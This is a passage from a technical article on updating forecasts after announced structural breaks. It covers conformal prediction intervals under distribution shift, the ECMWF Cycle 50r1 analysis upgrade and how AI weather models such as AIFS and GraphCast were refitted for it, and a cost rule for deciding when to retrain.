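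This evidence comes from a single event. The 28 one-month forecasts of lead times cover the same seven months in four regions, so they are far from independent, and there are only eight six-month forecasts. Katz recommends the curve when good intervals matter most and the shift is likely to go in one direction, and the step when the best single estimate matters most or the shift may reverse.

Katz also shows that a larger model can need more data than a short sample provides. In Katz's main model, each part of the series depends only on its own past. Letting every part depend on the past of every other added 144 parameters. For lead times one month ahead, the error rose from 0.92 to 1.46, which is worse than ignoring the break, and coverage fell from 80% to 45%. The simpler model's errors did show some dependence between the parts, so the added parameters described something real, but there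 were too few data to estimate them.

### Why retuning is harder than refitting

All these methods have settings, such as the length of a window, the rate of down-weighting or the number of periods over which to mix two models. Forecasters usually choose settings by cross-validation: they hold back some past data, forecast them with each candidate setting and keep the most accurate one. After a break, the held-back data come mostly from the old process, so the setting that forecasts them best may do badly on the new data.

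Exponential smoothing of the independent observations shows how far the rankings can change. The table gives mean squared errors one period ahead. The smoothing fraction is the weight on the latest observation.

| Smoothing fraction | No shift | Ten observations after a shift of 5 | Ten observations after a shift of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 103 | 112 | 425 |
| 0.1 | 105 | 108 | 215 |
| 0.2 | 111 | 111 | 122 |
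| 0.3 | 118 | 118 | 118 |

Cross-validation on the old data would select 0.05, the worst of the four settings after a large shift. Tuning on data from just after the shift will select 0.3, but that becomes the worst setting once the smoothed level has caught up. The best setting depends on the time since the break, so even a correct choice soon becomes outdated.

She also has too few new observations to compare settings. Once the series has settled at its new level, a fraction of 0.1 has a mean squared error about 6 lower than 0.2, but the weekly difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of about 30. She would need about 200 observations for an 80% chance of detecting a significant difference. With ten, she would choose the worse setting about a quarter of the time. Refitting needs much less data because each new observation directly informs the estimate of the level,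 whereas tuning depends on detecting small differences between forecasts that share most of their error. Holding back observations for validation also leaves fewer for fitting. If she holds back five of her ten, the estimation error of the new average doubles from 10 to 20.

Eklund and colleagues decided against cross-validation for choosing a window because data from after a recent break are too scarce. They chose the settings of their monitoring method arbitrarily, since there is no theory for how long to wait or to mix. Averaging over all windows avoids having to choose one. Averaging over a few settings is safe only if the range is sensible. In their simulations without a shift, averaging the forecasts from down-weighting rates of 10%, 20% and 30% was 25% worse than using all the data, because all three rates were too fast. Explicit break models also have settings, namely prior assumptions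 about how large changes tend to be. When Bauwens and colleagues varied these assumptions, one model's score for the whole forecast distribution worsened by as much as 13% on average.

She can use the simulated jumps to tune methods as well as to compare them before an announced break. The jumps give her many validation periods instead of one, and she can vary the setting with the number of weeks since the break. But the result depends on the jump sizes she assumes. Trial data under the new rule, which weather centres sometimes release before an upgrade, would give her a better idea of those sizes.

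## Prediction intervals after an announced break

Refitting improves the forecast, but whoever staffs the office also needs to know how far the actual count may be from it. A 90% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The forecaster could calculate one from her model, which assumes normally distributed shocks, but that assumption may be wrong. Conformal prediction instead uses the sizes of the model's past errors.

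### Setting the width from past errors

Suppose ten recent forecasts, for weeks she did not use in fitting the model, missed by these amounts, ignoring signs and sorted by size:

1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 19

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets the half-width for a 90% target to the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is 0.9 × (number of errors + 1), rounded up. With ten errors, 9.9 rounds up to 10, so her half-width is the largest error, 19. If her next forecast is 107, the interval runs from 88 to 126. For an 80% interval, the rank is 9 and the half-width is 14.

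The guarantee comes from treating next week's unknown error as the eleventh on the list. If the eleven errors are exchangeable, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains as being equally likely to appear in any order, the new one is equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks. It falls outside the interval only if it is the largest, so the interval has a 10/11, or 91%, chance of containing next week's value. The argument makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors or the quality of the model, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

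The 91% coverage is an average over all the sets of ten errors she might have collected. If hers happen to be unusually small, her interval is too narrow. With only ten errors, the true coverage of a particular interval typically differs from 91% by about 8 points.

### Why the guarantee fails at a break

After a break, the new error comes from a different process than the ten old ones, so it is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the eleven. Before the rule change, an interval with a half-width of 16.4 reports gives the frozen autoregression exactly 90% coverage. In the first week under the new rule, its errors average 30 reports and coverage falls to 9%. From the second week on, the errors average 15 reports and coverage is 56%.

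Giving old errors less weight helps, but slowly. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) applies exponential down-weighting to the errors. If the weights fall by 1% per period, the loss of coverage k periods after a break is guaranteed to be at most 0.99^k. This bound is still 37 percentage points after 100 periods, although the actual loss is usually much smaller. In a simulation of 2,000 observations with two breaks, ordinary 90% intervals covered 83.5% of outcomes, and intervals from weighted errors covered 88.4%. Also giving old data less weight when fitting the model raised coverage to 90.6% and made the intervals about 30% narrower than the ordinary ones.

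The last result is a reason to refit the point forecast before setting the interval width. The frozen autoregression needs a half-width of 27.8 to cover 90% of weeks under the new rule, but a model with the right average still needs only 16.4.

A prediction interval for Australian electricity prices had a loss of coverage similar to the one in the weekly count. On 1 October 2021, as the regulator had announced, the market began to settle payments on five-minute prices instead of half-hourly ones. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, used the errors before that date to set a 90% interval for the daily average price in New South Wales, then held it fixed. The interval covered 206 of the next 400 days, or 51.5%.

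The new rule probably explains only part of this. Li trained the forecasting model on 50 days between August and October 2020, so it was almost a year old at the switch. The 400 days also include the energy crisis of mid-2022, when the market operator suspended trading at market prices. Even an interval based on the first 49 days after the switch would have covered fewer than half of the next 351 days, so the errors must have grown again well after the announced date.

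### Two different aims

A trader bidding for tomorrow's electricity needs tomorrow's interval to have a 90% chance of containing the price. An auditor reviewing last quarter wants about 10% of its days to have fallen outside their intervals. Li measures the two needs separately:

reliability gap = expected distance between the next interval's chance of covering and 90%

frequency gap = distance between a finished period's share of misses and 10%

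Prediction intervals can meet their overall coverage target and still be useless. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the example of issuing the widest possible interval 90% of the time and a zero-width interval the other 10%. This gives 90% coverage overall without using the data, but no single interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

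Adaptive conformal inference is a serious method with a milder form of this problem. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed it for data whose process changes in unknown ways. In the version Li uses, the forecaster adjusts the half-width after every outcome:

new half-width = old half-width + step × (miss − 0.1)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a step of 5 reports, a miss widens the interval by 4.5 on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.5. The changes balance when one week in ten is a miss.

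Adding up all the changes over a period gives an exact identity:

misses − 0.1 × weeks = (final half-width − first half-width) ÷ step

Suppose the half-width rises from 16.4 to 26.4 in the 50 weeks after the rule change. The right side is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so there were exactly 7 misses instead of 5, whatever the data did in between. If the half-width is still 26.4 after 200 weeks, there were 22 misses instead of 20, a miss rate of 11%. As long as the half-width stays within some range, the number of excess misses stays bounded, and the gap between the miss rate and the 10% target shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of weeks. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of stock prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The miss rate stayed within the range expected by chance, while a fixed target level failed badly on some stocks.

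The identity does not show whether any particular interval was good. In a stable series with a step of 5, the half-width would typically vary between about 13 and 20 reports, so the chance that the interval covers the outcome would vary between roughly 81% and 95%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that with a fixed step this chance keeps returning to 0 and to 1, even if the process never changes. They propose shrinking the step over time and enlarging it again when the process seems to have changed.

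Keeping the share of misses close to its target conflicts with making each interval reliable, because even perfect intervals miss irregularly. If every interval had exactly a 90% chance of covering, 100 weeks would contain 10 misses, give or take 3. A method that always keeps the total closer to 10 has to make some intervals deliberately too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can, on any data, keep the gap between the share of misses and its target below a constant divided by the square root of the number of periods. On stable data, such a method can still be as reliable, in order of magnitude, as ordinary conformal prediction. Any tighter limit makes the individual intervals less reliable.

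### Two ways to restart at a known date

Li studies two methods for a forecaster who knows the date of the break. Both leave the point forecast frozen.

To recompute the interval, Li discards all errors from before the break date. The first two intervals are infinitely wide because there are too few errors. After that, the half-width is the 90th percentile of the errors since the break date, interpolated between neighbouring errors. Li also suggests keeping the old width until two new errors have arrived.

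For the ten errors above, Li's formula gives 14.5 instead of 19, because it interpolates one tenth of the way from the ninth error to the tenth. Such an interval covers only about 83% of outcomes on average. If the forecaster needs at least 90% coverage on average, she should use the rank from the original recipe, which requires at least nine errors. She should again leave the unusually large first error out of the weekly count.

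The reliability gap of the recomputed interval is at most

0.89 ÷ √n + 0.9 ÷ n

after n independent errors, whatever their distribution. The reason is that the forecaster uses the share of her sample below some width to estimate the true share, and the error of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Four times as many errors halve the gap. The formula is a worst case. It gives 0.145 after 49 errors, while the average gap in Li's simulations was about 0.035.

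No method that uses the date can shrink the gap at a faster rate for every error distribution. Li proves this with two distributions that are identical except that one has a small amount of probability moved from just above the 90% point to just below it. If that amount is less than about 1 ÷ √n, n errors are too few to tell the distributions apart. A width that gives the right coverage for one is off by about that amount for the other, so every method has a gap of that order for at least one of them.

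To restart the adaptive rule, Li sets the half-width on the announced date to the 90% point of all the errors so far, including old ones. She then triples the step for ten updates and lets it shrink back to normal. The proof that the frequency gap shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ n uses the same identity as before, with extra terms for the jump in width and the larger steps, and it requires bounded errors. When Li tested the two changes separately on four simulated breaks, the larger steps alone improved on the ordinary adaptive rule every time, and the jump alone made it worse every time.

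If the date of the break were unknown, a forecaster would first have to detect the break from the errors. The method in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) discards old errors whenever it detects a change, and the paper shows that the method's total reliability gap is close to the smallest possible. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) instead uses a second model to predict which state the process is in. That should work best when states recur, but a new reporting rule usually puts the process in a state the model has never seen.

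### Simulated breaks

Li simulated 1,000 series with noise of standard deviation 1 and a forecaster who knew everything about the process except the break. The next table gives the reliability gap at the 50th forecast after the announced date for three sizes of shift in the average. The rule change in the weekly count is comparable to a shift of 1.5.

| Method | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
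|---|---|---|---|
| All past errors | 0.010 | 0.442 | 0.894 |
| Errors since the date only | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Adaptive rule, restarted | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| Adaptive rule that tunes its own step (DtACI) | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Combination of 30 adaptive rules (AgACI) | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.052 |

The recomputed interval ignores everything before the date, so its gap is the same in every column. After the large shift, its gap is a third smaller than that of AgACI, the best of five methods that do not use the date. If nothing changed, its gap is 0.036, which is about twice DtACI's 0.017 and more than three times that of an interval based on all past errors. This disadvantage is largest early on. At the tenth forecast after a date when nothing changed, the gap was 0.097 for the recomputed interval and 0.018 for DtACI.

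Restarting the adaptive rule helped the auditor more than the trader. After a shift of 2, it reduced the frequency gap over the first 50 forecasts from 0.032 to 0.008. But even 50 perfect intervals would have an average frequency gap of 0.033 by chance, so the ordinary adaptive rule was already as close to 10% as perfect intervals would be. The restarted rule's reliability gap was still 0.065 after 5,000 forecasts, while the recomputed interval's gap kept shrinking at the predicted rate.

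### Nine announced breaks

Li then applied the methods to nine real changes, eight in electricity markets and one at the US Federal Reserve, and took the date of each from its announcement. The table shows how often the old 90% interval covered the outcome in the period after each change (400 days for most). It also gives the average reliability gaps of three methods, measured against later days.

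| Announced change | Old interval's coverage | Gap: errors since the date only | Gap: adaptive rule | Gap: adaptive rule, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, five-minute settlement, October 2021 | 51.5% | 0.491 | 0.433 | 0.416 |
| Federal Reserve decision, March 2022 | 66.0% | 0.036 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| Texas, new real-time market design, December 2025 | 76.9% | 0.069 | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| Texas, offer cap, January 2022 | 88.5% | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
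| Texas, second reserve rule change, March 2020 | 89.3% | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Australia, market price cap, July 2025 | 89.5% | 0.352 | 0.156 | 0.162 |
| Texas, first reserve rule change, March 2019 | 90.0% | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Eastern US, reserve pricing, October 2022 | 98.0% | 0.110 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| Australia, administered price cap, December 2022 | 99.0% | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.095 |

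In four of the nine cases, the old interval still covered between 88% and 90% of days, so it needed almost no correction. In three of those four, it was also the most reliable method Li tried. In two other cases, the errors had become smaller and the old interval was too wide.

The recomputed interval was more reliable than the ordinary adaptive rule in three cases, but the difference was clear only after the Federal Reserve's decision. Its gap of 0.352 after the Australian price cap change is far larger than the theory allows for a stable process, so the errors probably changed again after that date. The same happened after the switch to five-minute settlement, where every method did badly. Each row describes a single episode, so small differences between methods mean little.

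Restarting often can also do harm. Li recomputed the interval for daily changes in the ten-year US Treasury yield after each of 38 Federal Reserve decisions, which were about 31 trading days apart. On the tenth day after a decision, the average gap was 0.128, compared with 0.068 to 0.088 for the five methods that ignored the dates.

### When the break is small

Li measures the size of a break by how far the 90th percentile of the errors moves, in standard deviations of the old errors. In simulations, restarting the adaptive rule did not help for breaks of size 1.06 or less, but did for breaks of 1.89 or more. The weekly count's jump from 100 to 130 has a size of about 1.9. Of the nine real breaks, only five-minute settlement, with a size of 2.5, was large enough for a gain to be detectable in its data.

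If the rule change had raised the average count by only 10, the frozen model's errors would average 5 and the old interval would cover 86% of weeks, a reliability gap of 0.04. An interval recomputed from new errors alone would need about 35 weeks to become as reliable, so the forecaster would do better to keep the old width until then.

The forecaster does not know the size of the jump on the announced date, but an overlap period can help. If the office counted eight past weeks under both rules, she can score her model against the new-rule counts for those weeks and start with eight errors instead of none. With eight errors, she can tell a half-width of 28 from one of 16 fairly well, but not one of 18 from one of 16.

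## A weather centre's data change of May 2026

On 12 May 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) replaced the system that produces its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. AI weather models start their forecasts from that estimate, so the upgrade was an announced break in their inputs. ECMWF had run the old and new systems side by side for months and tested several AI models on both.

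### Where the inputs come from

Every six hours, ECMWF combines recent observations with a short forecast from its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The result, called the analysis, gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a global grid. An AI weather model typically takes the latest analyses and predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as an input for the next six-hour step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that small discrepancies at the start can grow along the way.

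Developers train most of these models on about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF produced ERA5 with the version of the IFS it was using in 2016. It has upgraded its daily analysis many times since then, and that analysis has a finer grid than ERA5, so it differs from the training data even between upgrades.

To reduce this mismatch, many developers fine-tune their models on recent analyses. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF did this with version 1.1 of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The model was trained for 260,000 steps on ERA5, then for about 7,900 steps on operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, with a peak learning rate about 40 times lower in the second phase. Google DeepMind did something similar with a version of its GraphCast model,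 according to *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024).

### What Cycle 50r1 changed

ECMWF calls each version of the IFS a cycle. Cycle 50r1 replaced Cycle 49r1, and *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) lists dozens of changes. The ocean and sea-ice model is new, and the atmospheric model accounts for snow on sea ice and differences in the ice's thickness for the first time. The analysis uses temperature readings 2 metres above the ground from each full 12-hour window instead of only its first six hours. The new version also treats thunderstorms and showers differently.

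The 12 May upgrade changed how the atmosphere was recorded, not the atmosphere itself. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) point out in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that it affected the analysis but not ERA5. An AI model trained on ERA5 therefore had the same training data but new inputs.

ECMWF announced the upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1 on 10 September 2025. The planned date moved from early 2026 to April and then to May, which is a reason to split the scores at the actual switch rather than the first announced date. Users received their first test data from the 18 February run, according to ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026). The switch came with the 06 UTC run on 12 May. ECMWF warned users in its *Confirmation* (2026) that the changes could critically affect their own processing.

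### The test before the switch

At the start of 2026, ECMWF was running four AI models from other organisations every day alongside its own: Pangu-Weather (Huawei), GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Aurora (Microsoft) and FourCastNet (Nvidia). In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) tested all of them from 21 January to 20 March, running each model once from the old analysis and once from the new one. They scored forecasts of variables higher in the atmosphere against the analysis of the same cycle, and forecasts of surface variables against weather station observations.

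| Model | Fine-tuning on recent analyses | Effect of the new cycle |
|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based) | Not applicable | Error fell |
| Pangu-Weather | No | About neutral |
| FourCastNet | No | About neutral |
| GraphCast | Yes | Error rose |
| Aurora | Yes | Error rose |
| AIFS v1.1 | Yes | Error rose |

The results were similar for upper-air and surface variables, though the surface scores varied more. GraphCast's average bias over the northern hemisphere barely changed, but on the sixth forecast day its bias was colder than before over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and its error rose there too. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues think the new treatment of sea ice may be the cause. Pangu-Weather's errors hardly changed anywhere.

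Even the models in the neutral group lost skill relative to the IFS, the usual baseline for AI weather models, because the IFS improved. Suppose an AI model's mean squared error was 10% below that of the IFS. If the upgrade lowers the IFS's error by 4% and leaves the AI model's unchanged, the AI model's skill falls from 0.10 to 0.06. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), which compares rainfall forecasts for Africa from 2020 to 2025, warns for this reason that the IFS is not a stationary benchmark and that readers should not give much weight to small differences.

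The test covered only two winter months, when sea ice and snow matter most in the north, so the effects in summer could be smaller or different. Each cycle also supplied both the starting point and the reference for its upper-air scores, so the scores for different cycles were measured against different references.

### Why the fine-tuned models were more sensitive

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helps a model forecast better from the analyses it was tuned on, but also makes it more sensitive to the exact analysis it starts from. When the analysis changes, the model loses part of the benefit.

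As an invented example, suppose that in some region the old analysis is 1 degree warmer than ERA5 and the new analysis is 0.5 degrees warmer. A model trained only on ERA5 tends towards ERA5's temperatures, so it was 1 degree too cold and is now 0.5 degrees too cold. A model fine-tuned on the old analysis had no bias and is now 0.5 degrees too warm. The upgrade made the fine-tuned model less accurate and the other model more accurate, and the two are now equally accurate. If the new analysis were instead 0.8 degrees warmer than ERA5, the fine-tuned model's error would still have risen, but it would remain the more accurate of the two.

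The test shows a clear pattern, but its five AI models differ in many other ways. Comparing one model with and without fine-tuning would give stronger evidence. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, built such a pair for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. They fine-tuned one version partly on operational analyses from 2020–2024. They used only ERA5 for the other because fine-tuning ties a model's skill to the source of its starting data. They expected the first version to cope better with real-time data because the operational analyses came from several IFS cycles.

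An earlier IFS upgrade had already caused trouble for AIFS. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, reports that version 1.0 performed very well at first but later forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. AIFS had learned an unphysical link from wet soil to rain, and a new IFS cycle had changed the soil moisture in the analysis. ECMWF corrected the problems in the analysis and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture, which also improved its scores slightly. The faulty link had done no visible harm until the inputs changed, so good scores on the old data could not have revealed it.

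### Refitting on five months of new data

ECMWF had to replace its AI models on the day of the switch. ECMWF (2026) explains in its notes on the upgrade that AIFS ENS, which produces a set of possible forecasts instead of one, also got worse when it started from the new analysis. For the replacement, AIFS v2, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had five months of data from early versions of Cycle 50r1. They tried two strategies:

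1. Keep the old training and add a final fine-tuning step on the new data alone.
2. Add the new data to the operational analyses already used for fine-tuning, and train on both together.

The second strategy worked better. With the first, the model either overfitted the new data or did not learn them well enough, depending on the learning rate.

Five months of data amount to about 600 analyses, and consecutive ones resemble each other. A network with so many parameters (about 230 million in the related model AIFS-SUBS) can easily learn the peculiarities of one winter or one summer. A low learning rate prevents this, but then the model hardly adapts. Mixing old and new analyses avoids both problems because the old ones still describe how weather systems move and develop, which the upgrade did not change. For the same reason, the forecaster with the weekly count kept her old weeks to estimate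 the carry-over coefficient.

Mixing old and new analyses also has a drawback. If each analysis counts equally, the new ones make up only about 6% of the seven years of fine-tuning data, so the model learns mostly from the old ones. This may be why it did not fully adapt to the new analysis. Chantry and colleagues expect more data from Cycle 50r1, covering more of the year, to improve the next version.

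Other organisations could use the overlap period too. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained Google's operational weather model on analyses up to 30 June 2026, including the experimental ones ECMWF produced from 20 January to 11 May. The training data included 162 days under the new cycle, along with older analyses back to 2016. Most of their published scores are for an earlier version trained on data up to the end of 2023, so those scores don't show how well the operational model performs after the change.

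Another approach is to convert the inputs instead of refitting the forecasting model. *WeatherBridge* (2026) describes a network that converts operational analyses to resemble ERA5 data before a model trained on ERA5 uses them. This is similar to converting the office's new counts back to the old rule. It avoids refitting, but any error in the conversion enters every forecast.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

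Chantry and colleagues compared AIFS v2 with its predecessor in several ways, using forecasts from January to March 2026. The table shows the results for the version that gives a single forecast.

| Comparison | What differs between the two sides | Result for v2 |
|---|---|---|
| v2 from the new analysis, v1.1 from the old one, each scored against its own analysis | Model, inputs and truth | Mostly better over the first five days, but the error in Arctic 2-metre temperature up to 30% larger |
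| Both from the new analysis, both scored against it | Model | Clearly better |
| As in the first row, but scored against observations | Model and inputs | Smaller losses near the surface |

All three results can be true at once. Suppose v1.1 had a typical Arctic error of 2.0 degrees with the old analysis, and v2 has one of 2.6 degrees with the new analysis. The error is then 30% higher than before. If v1.1 would have had an error of 3.0 degrees with the new analysis, v2's error is also 13% lower than that of the model it replaced.

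The second comparison is the relevant one for choosing a model, because nobody could start a forecast from the old analysis after 12 May. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the new data, because AIFS v2 also differs from v1.1 in other ways, such as its first forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). Comparing two copies of v2, one fine-tuned with the new data and one without, would show how much of the gain came from those five months.

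Chantry and colleagues attribute the Arctic result in the first comparison to the new treatment of snow on sea ice, which changed near-surface temperatures in the analysis. The v2 model had not fully learned the new pattern, which worsened its scores against the new analysis.

Most users want to know whether the forecasts match the weather, and scores against observations come closest to measuring that. The losses were less evident in these scores. The ensemble version of AIFS generally still forecast Arctic temperatures better than the new IFS. But there are few thermometers on sea ice, so the observations provide little evidence about the area where the scores against the analysis were worst.

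The physics-based model's own scores also depend on how the comparison is made. The new cycle lets waves travel into sea ice, where the old one blocked them. Chevallier and colleagues report that, as a result, forecasts of the time between waves had a larger root mean squared error but a better correlation with the analysis. In Polichtchouk and colleagues' tests, the ensemble's scores for wind near the surface were up to 3% worse than before, but the two cycles were almost equal once the researchers accounted for a single station not representing a whole grid cell.

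### The end of the external models

ECMWF stopped running Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet on the day of the switch. A fall in accuracy in two of the four models had started the discussion, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also give other reasons. Pangu-Weather and Aurora do not forecast rain. The developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had produced newer models that forecast probabilities. The German, Canadian and American weather services had also begun to publish forecasts from their own AI models, so users had up-to-date alternatives.

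ECMWF could in principle have fine-tuned the old models again, but it chose to put the effort into AIFS. Anyone who still wants forecasts from the four models can run them on ECMWF's open data. The break gave the centre an occasion to ask whether each model was still worth maintaining, which it had not been forced to do while the data were stable.

### Fine-tuning on another centre's analyses

Fine-tuning a model on the analyses it will start from usually helps. The US weather agency NOAA improved GraphCast's forecasts, especially those starting from American data, by fine-tuning the model on the agency's own analyses, according to ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. In *AIFS-COMPO* (2026), a version of ECMWF's air-quality model trained only on a reanalysis had almost no correlation with observed coarse particle pollution by the second forecast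 day. Fine-tuning on operational data made the errors much smaller and steadier, though the physics-based model remained more accurate.

*CSU-PCAST* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where extra training on a new data source did not help. The researchers trained a rainfall model on ERA5 and satellite estimates of rain from 1998 to 2018. In use, the model starts from the analyses of the American Global Forecast System, so they tried an extra round of training with those analyses as inputs. Forecasts of light rain stayed about the same, but forecasts of heavier rain, with thresholds of 10 to 20 mm in six hours, got clearly worse, and they left the extra training out of the final model.

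They offer two possible explanations but don't choose between them. The model may have absorbed errors in the American analyses instead of correcting them, or the extra training may have weakened patterns it had learned from ERA5. They used a learning rate of one ten-millionth, less than a hundredth of the peak rate in AIFS's fine-tuning, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a more thorough adaptation would have worked. But it shows that a small, cautious update can do harm, so an organisation needs to compare the updated model with the old one before it switches.

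### Statistical corrections and recomputed forecasts

Weather services faced this problem long before AI models. Since the 1950s they have used statistics to correct the systematic errors of physics-based forecasts, and every new version of the weather model changes those errors. Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, study one simple correction:

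corrected forecast = a + b × raw forecast

Here b is the standard deviation of past observations divided by that of past forecasts, and a is set so that the corrected forecasts have the same average as the observations. Suppose the observed temperatures at a station average 12 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, and the forecasts average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Then b is 1.25 and a is −0.5, and the corrected forecasts average 12. An upgrade then improves the weather model, so that its forecasts average 11 with a standard deviation of 5. The old correction raises their average to 13.25. The raw forecasts are now 1 degree too cold on average and the corrected ones 1.25 degrees too warm, so the old correction makes the bias larger.

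The standard remedy is to run the new version of the model on past dates. Meteorologists call the results reforecasts, and the forecaster can re-estimate a and b from them as if the new version had always existed. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, call this the ideal solution but note that it uses computing power that could run a more detailed model instead. According to ECMWF's *Detailed model description*, the centre makes 101 forecasts every day for up to 46 days ahead. On every odd day of the month it also makes 11 forecasts from the same date in each of the past 20 years, 220 in all, so the reforecasts use about as much computing as the daily forecasts. ECMWF has changed the cycle 12 times since the start of 2015, roughly once a year. It started the reforecasts for Cycle 50r1 on 13 May, the day after the switch.

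Services without reforecasts often re-estimate the correction from a window of recent weeks. This method adapts by itself, but Vannitsem and colleagues note that its accuracy often drops for a while after an upgrade. For rare events such as extreme rain, a long record that includes several model versions can be better than a short uniform one, because the short one contains too few cases. Forecasters can then add an input that marks the version, like the step variable for the office's rule change. Some corrections still work well after upgrades without refitting, as the frozen wind-gust corrections in Germany did.

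Demaeyer and Vannitsem propose a method that needs less computing because it avoids reforecasts. They treat the upgrade as a small disturbance of the old model and use the model's equations to calculate how it changes the averages and standard deviations, which gives new values of a and b. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, this worked for forecasts up to four days ahead, about as long as the correction itself was useful. The method requires a small change that researchers can describe mathematically, which is much harder for an upgrade with dozens of changes, like Cycle 50r1.

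Re-estimating is not enough if the meaning of an input changes. ECMWF corrects its rainfall forecasts with decision trees, which sort forecasts by weather type and apply a different correction to each. The first input in each tree is the share of rain that is convective, meaning it comes from showers and thunderstorms, which the model calculates separately from other rain. According to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026), the new model cycle usually passes 40% of the rain and snow in a shower to the part of the model that handles widespread rain. A shower that once counted as entirely convective may now have a convective share nearer 0.6, below the highest cut-off in the old trees, about 0.75.

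ECMWF therefore redesigned the trees rather than only refitting them. It kept the share as the first input, moved a measure of atmospheric instability higher up and added the dryness of the air near the ground. The number of end points rose from about 400 to about 1,400, and the minimum number of past cases behind each rose from about 200 to about 2,000.

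## Deciding when to refit, retune or replace

ECMWF had five months of new data before it switched, so it could replace its models on the day of the switch. Most forecasters have to update after the change, with little new data, so they need a policy for when to do it. They can update on a fixed schedule, such as every month or quarter, regardless of the errors. They can instead use an alarm policy and update when the errors or inputs change by more than chance would explain, or use a cost rule and update when keeping the old model will probably cost more than changing it.

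### The cost rule

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derives the rule from two costs. Updating costs C, which covers staff time, computing and the risk that the new version fails. If the process has shifted, keeping the old model until the next chance to update costs B in worse forecasts. Let p be the probability that the process has shifted. A forecaster who updates pays C either way, and one who waits pays p × B on average. Updating is therefore cheaper when

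p > C ÷ B

In Katz's illustration, an update costs about $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day. If the process has certainly shifted, an early update pays for itself when the next scheduled update is more than two days away. If the forecaster is unsure, updating early is worthwhile when p, the probability of a shift, exceeds 2 divided by the number of days until the next scheduled update. That threshold is 29% for a week and about 2% for three months, so a forecaster on a quarterly schedule should update early even on quite weak evidence. Katz suggests doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. In this example, doing so moves the two-day break-even point to between half a day and eight days.

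Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, writes the threshold as C ÷ (C + W), where W is the extra cost of waiting if the process has shifted. Waiting saves the cost of the update, so W = B − C and the two formulas agree.

Both formulas assume that an update removes the error. Soon after a break it cannot, because the forecaster has to estimate the new process from a few observations. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, also by Katz, counts only the loss that the actual update would avoid. Suppose the updated model's remaining error costs x over the same period, whether or not the process has shifted. Updating then costs C + x, and the rule becomes

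p > (C + x) ÷ B

For the weekly count, suppose losses are proportional to squared error. The frozen model's mean squared error is 325, which is 225 above the best possible value of 100, and this excess costs $500 a day. The next chance to update is two weeks away, so B is 14 × $500 = $7,000. The forecaster considers adding the average of n recent errors to her forecasts, which would leave an excess of 100 ÷ n.

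| New errors she can average | Excess error after updating | Cost of that excess over two weeks | Update if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | $0 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | $311 | 19% |
| 4 | 25 | $778 | 25% |
| 2 | 50 | $1,556 | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | $3,111 | 59% |

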